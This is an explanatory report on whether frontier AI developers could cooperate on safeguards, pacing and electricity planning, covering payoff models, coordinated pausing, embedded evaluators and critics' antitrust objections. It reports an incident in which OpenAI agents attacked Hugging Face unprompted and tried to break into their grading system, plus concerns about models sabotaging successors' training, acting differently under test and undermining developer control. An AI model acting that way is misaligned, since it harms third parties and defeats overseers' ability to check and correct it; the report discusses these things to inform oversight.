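# Whether AI developers could cooperate on safeguards and on planning electricity for AI

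## What developers could cooperate on, and how AI's use of electricity is measured

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026 the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which runs the AI business xAI. They compete hard for customers, researchers and capital, but some of their leaders think the technology's risks call for joint action, and this has led to two proposals. The first is to cooperate on safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk of harm from a model, such as testing before release, monitoring in use or protection against theft. The most ambitious version includes pacing, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly than competition alone would lead them to. The second, more mundane proposal is that the companies help to build a shared estimate of how much electricity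 AI will need.

The developers depend on a long chain of suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle run clouds, renting out computing from their data centres. Many of the buildings belong to none of these companies. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes how specialist firms with private-equity backing often build a campus and lease it to a technology company, which makes it hard to tell who is responsible for its electricity demand. Utilities such as Duke Energy and Pacific Gas and Electric supply the power. Grid operators balance supply and demand across a region and plan for its needs. They include PJM Interconnection, whose territory includes the data centres of Northern Virginia, and ERCOT in Texas.

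### Five forms of cooperation

Cooperation among rivals can mean anything from passing on a warning to agreeing not to build something. The five forms below are ordered from least to most binding.

Sharing information is the least binding form of cooperation, because a company that shares a fact can still act as it likes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the industry body's member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell each other about flaws in their models (such as a prompt that gets round the safeguards), threats such as attempted break-ins, and "capabilities of concern", such as skill at developing biological weapons or at hacking. The energy example is still only a recommendation. *Bridging the Gap for Powering Data Centers* (2026), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, names hourly forecasts of load (the power that a customer,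 or all customers together, draw from the grid) as a low-cost way to shorten timelines and reduce uncertainty.

Joint research takes staff and money, but nobody is obliged to act on the results. There is a better example of it in energy than in safeguards. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) runs a programme on flexible load, meaning demand that a data centre can cut or move for some hours when the grid is short of power. Utility Dive reported that the founding members included Google, Meta and Nvidia, alongside Duke Energy, Southern Company, PJM and ERCOT. The programme now has more than 65 members, according to EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*. In one British test in December 2025, a cluster of AI chips met all of more than 200 power targets and cut its load by up to 40%, responding in under a minute. However, the operator had first taken the cluster out of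 normal production, and EPRI itself calls the demonstration small. On safeguards, the idea of joint research goes back at least to 2019. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were then at OpenAI, listed work on shared research and engineering problems as one of four strategies for getting AI companies to cooperate.

A common standard sets how companies describe or measure something, so that their figures are comparable. For safeguards, one example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI systems. For energy, EPRI released a framework called Flex MOSAIC in March 2026 that sorts large electricity users into five classes of flexibility, based on how much notice a site needs before cutting its use, how much it can cut, for how long and how often. More than 50 organisations have signed a letter of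 support, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and the grid operator MISO. Signing such a letter requires little of an organisation, but the framework will matter if grid operators start to write its classes into their contracts.

Mutual commitments with outside checks go further, since each company promises conduct and somebody else looks at whether it delivers. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

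1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they turn up.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to discuss standards. In December they set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

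The nearest equivalent for energy is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it, according to the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026). They promised to build, bring or buy new power generation to cover their needs and to pay for infrastructure upgrades, the American Public Power Association reported. The pledge is subject to little outside oversight. It contains no specific new policies, according to Semafor's *Big Tech pledges to cover AI data center power costs* (2026), and much of the work falls to state and local regulators.

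Joint limits, the most restrictive form of cooperation, are agreements among competitors on what they will not build or release, or on how fast they will advance. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the four biggest AI companies came out for a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. They shared a wish to slow down but set no terms that one company could hold another to. There is no example of a joint limit on energy. The March pledge covers who pays for new supply, but not how much power the companies may use.

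The ranking is rough. For example, a standard that a regulator adopts can bind a company more tightly than a promise the company made at the White House.

### Why a company races when it would rather not

Any leading developer could slow down on its own, but Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the proposals developers' leaders floated in September depend on the others joining in. The reason is a collective action problem, in which all parties would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Askell and colleagues describe how this could arise in AI. If one company spends less on safety in order to move faster, it becomes more likely to come first, and its rivals become less likely to. The rivals then have a reason to cut their own spending on safety, and the first company may end up no further ahead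 than before, with every company's products riskier.

The table below sets out this logic for two companies, A and B. Each chooses once between developing carefully and racing, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented, and a higher number is better for the company that gets it.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
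| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would have got if both had been careful.

With these payoffs, assurances between the two companies achieve nothing. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B being careful. Care is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Racing is worth *p* + 1 more than care, so A's temptation to race grows as A becomes surer that B will be careful.

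The payoffs can change, though. Besides greater trust, Askell and colleagues name four changes that favour cooperation: a larger reward for mutual care, a smaller loss for the company that is careful alone, a smaller gain for the one that races alone, and a worse result when both race. Regulation, liability for damage and customers who pay for safety all push in these directions. Suppose they cut the gain from racing against a careful rival from 5 to 2.5. A then does better by being careful whenever *p* is above two thirds. Evidence about what B is doing can now change A's decision, so disclosure becomes useful.

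The model assumes that being first is an advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that it may not be, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and from the market's response. They also warn that single-round games make the outlook seem too bleak, since rivals who meet repeatedly can reward care and punish carelessness. The model also leaves out that care comes in degrees and that a company may be unable to tell whether its rival has kept an agreement.

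A contest with this structure can also benefit the public. Customers gain from a price war between two shops, for example, which is one reason competition law forbids the shops from agreeing to end it. Askell and colleagues have in mind a narrower kind of cooperation, in which companies would stop competing on how little they spend on safety but would still compete on everything else.

### Power, energy and the wait for a connection

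Electricity planning uses two quantities that news reports often confuse, power and energy. Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity at a given moment, and for large data centres it is usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Energy is power added up over time. A site that draws one gigawatt for an hour uses one gigawatt-hour, and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh). Planners need both figures because peak demand determines how many power stations and lines a region must have, while the yearly total determines how much fuel the stations burn.

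Consider a campus with a capacity of 1 GW that runs at 80% of it on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours = 7,008 gigawatt-hours, or about 7 TWh a year.

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. One such campus would have added about 1.4% to that. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) puts the whole world's electricity consumption that year at 28,600 TWh, to which the campus would have added about 0.02%. Data centres take a much larger share of demand in some cities, reaching 42% in Frankfurt and nearly 80% in Dublin, according to figures that Tanner and colleagues collected.

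That total depends heavily on the 80% figure. At 60%, the same campus uses 5.3 TWh. Operators fill a data centre with servers gradually and often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first, the IEA notes, so the size of a data centre's connection shows little more than the maximum it could use.

Electricity use also depends on whether servers are training a model or running one. Training builds a model by having thousands of chips work on one job for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and it continues for as long as people use the model. Tanner and colleagues cite some estimates that put inference at 80–90% of the computing power used for AI. Training uses electricity in larger, less even blocks, and Anthropic has estimated that training a single frontier model will take 5 GW by 2027.

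Data centres can also delay some AI work or move it elsewhere. In a field trial at an Oracle data centre, software slowed or paused less urgent jobs and sent inference requests to other regions, which cut the site's power use by 25% for three hours.

Companies that publish figures at all often report energy per request. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, including idle back-up machines and the 9% that cooling and power delivery add. Other firms count different things. Some leave out training, or report a median where another reports a mean, and Tanner and colleagues conclude that comparing models is extremely difficult. The existing international standards for data centres, the ISO/IEC 30134 series, measure a whole building and cannot separate AI from other computing. A working group of the engineering body IEEE is drafting a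 standard, P7100, that would measure AI separately.

Calculating AI's total electricity use requires knowing the number of requests of each kind, as well as the energy each uses. Developers and cloud companies hold the request counts. The IEA calculates that simple AI text queries would use less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional web search, but generating video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple query.

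Planners rely on a cruder measure, the connection request. Before a data centre can draw power, its developer must apply to a utility or grid operator for a stated amount at a stated site, and the application often leads to work on new lines or substations. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but Tanner and colleagues report that the average wait for a large new connection in the established hubs of Europe and North America is seven to ten years. Developers therefore have reason to apply early and in several places. By some estimates, they request five to ten times the capacity they will build. If the owner of the 1 GW campus applies to five utilities, each may plan for 7 TWh a year, although only one will supply the campus. Duplicate requests resemble racing in the payoff table because each improves one company's chances of an early connection but lengthens the queue for everybody.

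A planner could clear up much of this by asking the company which of the five sites it means to build. The company has reasons not to answer. Competitors would learn from the site, size and date where it is expanding and how fast, and the disclosure might raise the price of land it still needs to buy. Some owners conceal planned locations for security or competitive advantage, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, and large technology firms often build through subsidiaries that mask their presence. No central database covers the data centres in operation, under construction or in planning.

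Developers are similarly reluctant to cooperate on safeguards, because the plans that would be useful to disclose are also valuable to competitors. A developer that warns its rivals of a dangerous new capability also reveals what its next model can do, and one that agrees to a slower pace has to let somebody see its schedule.

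## The case for developers cooperating on safeguards

Supporters of cooperation think AI companies would like to be more careful than competition allows, and Askell and colleagues believe this is true of many developers. If so, an agreement on safety would give the companies something they already want.

Customers, liability and regulation encourage safety in most industries. A drug company, for example, gains a great deal by reaching the market first, but these pressures discourage it from cutting corners on safety. Askell and colleagues expect these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and its developers may not know either, because neural networks are hard to interpret. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, such as defendants whom a court assesses with biased software. Damages from the worst accidents could exceed what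 any company could pay. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another.

Cooperation among developers could fill part of this gap. Its prospects depend on trust and on the payoffs in the game between companies A and B. Askell and colleagues describe several factors that affect these prospects. Openness about plans builds trust, but trust can also collapse quickly, because a company that shows distrust gives its rivals a reason to distrust it in return. Forgiving an ambiguous move can therefore be worthwhile. A company that is alone in being careful loses more when the winner of a race takes most of the market. A company has more to gain from cutting corners when the leaders are close together, since saving a little time can then change who comes first. A company that underrates the risks will not see how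 much it stands to lose if everybody races, and its more cautious rivals will have less reason to trust it.

In 2018, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A rival that believed this would have less to fear from taking its time.

There is also an argument for agreeing early. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single round, so developers would lose the advantage of dealing with the same rivals repeatedly. Lawsuits and lost customers would come too late to influence a company that already had a decisive lead.

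### Pausing when a model fails a test

Coordinated pausing, a scheme by Alaga and Schuett, turns this reasoning into a procedure:

1. A developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities, and the model fails.
2. The developer pauses the work that produced the model.
3. The other developers receive a warning and pause similar work.
4. Researchers study the danger and look for safeguards against it.
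5. Work resumes once the safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into the control systems of a power grid. It stops developing the model and tells its rivals what kind of capability it has found. They stop developing models likely to have the same capability but can continue their other work. As long as they all pause, a company doesn't fall behind its rivals by reporting a problem.

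The scheme has voluntary, contractual and auditor-run versions. In the voluntary version, each company decides for itself whether to pause when it hears of a failed test. This is the easiest to start, but a company that reports a danger may show its rivals what is possible while they carry on. In the contractual version, the companies agree beforehand which results oblige them to pause. This makes it safer to report a danger, but the companies must first agree on the tests, and competition law may be an obstacle. In the auditor-run version, one outside body tests every participant's models, and a failure by any of them triggers the pause. Rivals then need not show one another their results, but the auditor gains a lot of influence over the industry.

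All three versions depend on the quality of the tests. A developer has less reason to look hard for failures if it expects that finding one would halt its work, and a model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in normal use.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In 2026 the developers began publicly discussing slowing down. The first major statement was Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Scientific American dates to 4 June. It reported that, as of May, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

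Favaro and Clark also described an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best, while the agents closed 97%. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and humans had chosen both the problem and the scoring. Even so, Favaro and Clark thought AI might become able to design its own successor, which they call recursive self-improvement. Faults in a model's aims could then worsen from one generation to the next.

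According to the essay, Anthropic expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Favaro and Clark argued that a pause by one company would achieve much less, since it would mainly change who was in front. They wanted several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. The parties would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Coordinated pausing proposes that a failed test trigger the pause and adequate safeguards lift it, but its three versions differ on who adjudicates.

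Such an offer protects Anthropic from being careful alone. It also commits Anthropic to nothing until others act and a means of verification exists. The essay promised research on ways to verify, and Anthropic said it would bring other AI companies and policymakers together to discuss them.

Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories, who later numbered 1,171, included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

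Almost half of the July signatories worked at Anthropic, so the statement is weaker evidence of agreement across the industry than the total suggests. But senior researchers at rival companies signed on to the same concern, and Askell and colleagues regard this kind of common knowledge as an important first step towards cooperation. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help create that common knowledge. He also wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, noted in her comment that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

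In August, OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). A company can evidently delay one model on its own. The case for cooperation is about longer delays, during which rivals could overtake a company that slowed down alone.

The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that public concern grew in September after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace.

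Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the system grading their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no calculation for the timing of this forecast. The incident is stronger evidence for his argument than the forecast, and he said that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere.

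Amodei also said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Current models do show such behaviour and can be studied. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

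OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied within hours that he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development. In *Dario Is Right*, Grech (2026) quotes him as calling independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and adding, "we will do the same". Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centres, so Musk is not purely a rival. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya read the essay as a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic's hands. President Trump also rejected the idea, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

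### What Amodei and Altman proposed

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that developers would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outsiders would confirm they had done so. Pacing would not end training or technical progress. He set out three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

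In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei acknowledges that some of this is legally difficult and would require government support. In the third step, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

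Anthropic promised access for evaluators unconditionally, but made a slower pace depend on coordination with others. Altman's only specific promise was also about evaluators. He endorsed pacing without saying how much OpenAI would slow down, or when. Musk's three-word statement did not commit xAI to anything.

Amodei starts with evaluators because no company can rely on a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody can check it. The game between companies A and B shows how much the quality of the checking matters. Suppose that evaluators expose a company that secretly races with probability *r*, early enough for its careful rival to start racing too. Both companies then get 1. On average, racing against a careful rival now brings 5 − 4*r* instead of 5, and being careful against a racing rival brings *r* instead of 0. For any *r* above one third, A does better by being careful when:

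*p* > (1 − *r*) / (3*r* − 1)

If evaluators expose half of all secret racing, A has no reason to be careful, even if it is certain that B will be. If they expose three quarters, A does better by being careful if it thinks there is more than a one-in-five chance that B will be. With these payoffs, moderately good checking can change a company's decision even when trust is low, but poor checking may not change it.

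### Evaluators inside the companies

Before 2026, outside evaluators often saw only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing this late can miss the most serious problems. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and during that time a misaligned model could interfere with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that a check of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do such work, but its point about timing holds whoever does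 the evaluating.

Anthropic acted first, six days after Amodei's essay. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the company and the consultancy Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way of paying for independent evaluation. How evaluators are paid matters because one that depends on a developer for its income has a reason to avoid offending it.

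On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic believes evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic lets independent researchers look “under the hood”* (in Ukrainian) that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto publication, but it can require METR to remove information in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

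In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. An early test came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

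This is a real drawback, but it does not defeat the purpose of the arrangement. A rival deciding whether to slow down does not need Anthropic's research secrets if it trusts METR's conclusion about them. But the conclusion must be fairly clear, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for people who had seen it.

OpenAI has gone less far. On 22 September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Its first placements followed in November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations:

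- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether its models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions.
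- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review on site of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug its training.

OpenAI grants access according to what each assessment needs, whereas Altman had promised access like an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the terms. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused an attestation and how this limits its conclusions.

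NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the programme appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them. He notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

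Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore both acted on the measure that each could take alone, Anthropic more fully than OpenAI. METR works inside both companies, so they also have one part of auditor-run coordinated pausing, an outside body that can examine rival developers' models. For METR's findings to lead to a joint pause, the two companies would have to agree in advance which results would make them both stop.

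## The case against agreements among rivals, and the case for public rules

Some critics of a pact between the leading AI companies think the companies don't need one, because each can slow down by itself. Others expect a pact to protect today's leaders from competition. Still others think private companies shouldn't settle questions of public safety. The critics include an adviser to President Trump and a regulator appointed by President Biden, and they want quite different alternatives.

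### Slowing down without an agreement

David Sacks, who coordinated AI policy at the White House until March 2026 and still chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied to Amodei's September essay within about a day. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his argument that the two companies are the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". He rejected the waiver from competition law that they wanted in return, saying it would let them "form a cartel", a group of competitors who agree to restrict competition. He also opposed an approval process for new models that would override product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product.

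Sacks thinks liability and market pressure already discipline AI companies. From 9 December 2026, the European Union extends strict product liability to standalone software, so an injured person must prove that the software was defective but not that its maker was careless.

Anthropic's reply, which Favaro and Clark gave in June, is that a pause by one company mainly changes who is ahead. This reply is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company that is three months ahead can spend three extra months on a model and still come first, but the year or two that Amodei wants is probably longer than any developer's lead.

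His advice could also mean either that Anthropic and OpenAI should agree with each other not to build superintelligence, or that each should decide this separately. An agreement would be a joint limit, which is what the companies want the waiver for. If they decided separately, neither could be sure that the other would hold back.

Liability could still have the same effect as a pact if it were heavy enough. In the game between companies A and B, suppose a company that races expects to pay damages worth *L*, whatever its rival does. Racing then brings 5 − *L* against a careful rival and 1 − *L* against a racing one, while care still brings 3 and 0, respectively.

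- If *L* is below 1, both companies race, as before.
- If *L* is between 1 and 2, racing pays only against a careful rival, so the likeliest result is that one company races and the other does not.
- If *L* is above 2, care is better whatever the rival does, and neither company needs an assurance from the other.

But *L* is the amount a company expects to pay, which can be much less than the harm it might cause. Victims have to trace the harm to a particular model and, as Askell and colleagues pointed out, the worst accidents could cost more than any company could pay. Liability should work reasonably well when an AI agent damages a customer's systems, but much less well for the catastrophes that Amodei fears.

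Sacks also doubted the people who would do the checking. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes him as calling METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He wrote that if the companies insisted on their own regulatory framework, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture", which is when an industry gains control of the rules or officials that should restrain it. Anthropic's view that evaluators should own no shares in the company answers only part of his complaint about METR, because evaluators and the company can still have backers and former colleagues in common. A rival deciding whether to slow down based on METR's assessment has as much reason as Sacks to ask about such ties.

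### Whether a pact would protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law. On 15 September he said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, but that his remark was the first public sign of how the administration saw the proposal.

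The combination of regulation and an exemption alarmed Ferguson. Regulation can create barriers to entry, which are costs or conditions a newcomer must meet before competing. An exemption would then let the companies already in the market coordinate with one another. He thought the companies wanted barriers that would "insulate their incumbency from challenge".

By October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is a lasting protection against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse, but they propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies until the federal government takes the lead. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze'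 could make big AI companies bigger*, reports that other critics worry a slowdown would consolidate the leaders' power just as many other companies are trying to catch up.

Aidan Gomez has a commercial stake in this because he runs Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI systems for banks, telecommunications firms and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few Silicon Valley companies writing them. Like Sacks, he calls the proposal a cartel, and he offers two precedents.

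Gomez's first precedent is American credit ratings. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, gave official status to three rating firms in 1975 because its rules on capital depended on trustworthy ratings of bonds. It never published criteria for a fourth to qualify. Bond issuers paid the firms to rate their bonds. There were still only three firms 25 years later, and they went on to give subprime mortgage securities their top grade before the financial crisis. Gomez's other precedent is a 1985 exemption from European competition law for carmakers, who had argued that they needed control over who could sell and service modern cars because the cars were complex and safety-critical.

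The credit-rating case is a good warning about evaluators whose income depends on the companies they assess. It is weaker evidence against an agreement on the pace of AI development, because the rating firms were judging other companies' products, not agreeing to slow down their own, and a regulator created the barrier that protected them. A badly written public rule could protect METR or Accenture in the same way. The car case is closer to an agreement on pace, since an industry used safety to justify control over other people's businesses.

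Amodei had answered the charge of entrenchment in August, before any of these critics spoke, in an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker. He wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He gave two examples: California's AI safety law, SB 53, which exempts companies below a threshold of $500 million, and government testing that is more rigorous for frontier models than for weaker ones. He said the idea in *Pacing the Frontier*, the joint statement of July, was to slow the very best models without constraining the companies behind them, or at least that Anthropic would prefer to implement it this way. Other signatories may have had something else in mind.

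Such a limit would help a company like Cohere catch up but not overtake the leaders, because any challenger that reached the frontier would also come under the limit. The leaders would keep their customers and have less reason to fear being overtaken. How much this protected them would depend on how quickly the limit rose and who set it. Amodei's reply therefore doesn't fully answer Gomez. Cohere would probably benefit from an exemption for smaller companies, but if the leaders wrote the exemption, they could also change it.

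### Who should decide

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called big technology companies' attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure" and asked Congress to help regulate AI, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the harms worse, but thinks this is a reason not to rely on the industry. He points out that Amodei's worry led him to call for a slower pace but not to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Altman did delay OpenAI's listing, until the company could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so the delay may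 not have slowed its work.

Karpf objects more specifically to embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a criticism of Anthropic, but it cannot fine the company or stop a release. Its findings could still matter to a rival deciding whether to keep to a pact, though they would do little about a developer that had never joined one.

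Many Americans share the critics' distrust. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These figures give some support to a slower pace, but they don't show whom respondents would trust to set it.

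An American statute would not satisfy everybody either. In *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), Gomez told The Canadian Press that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of making AI safe. People in Canada or India have no more say over Congress than over Anthropic. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) suggests an international compromise. AI executives had recently proposed at a G7 meeting that governments and companies share some oversight through a common system for setting standards. Brookings recommends that the G7 accept, provided that governments and civil society take part and somebody can enforce the standards.

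Amodei is closer to these critics than the talk of cartels suggests. He calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company and writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. According to the Patriot Post, he also thought it would help if the American government agreed to "mediate or at least enable" talks between the companies. Unlike Khan and Karpf, he wants the companies to start before a law exists, because Congress can take several years to act and he expects AI to change drastically in less time than that.

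### What public rules could require

The fullest proposal for a federal testing law came from Anthropic, one of the companies it would bind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that the company had until then mainly supported transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written too early might have burdened companies while missing the real dangers. By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough for a testing law, largely because Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much damage frontier models could do to cybersecurity.

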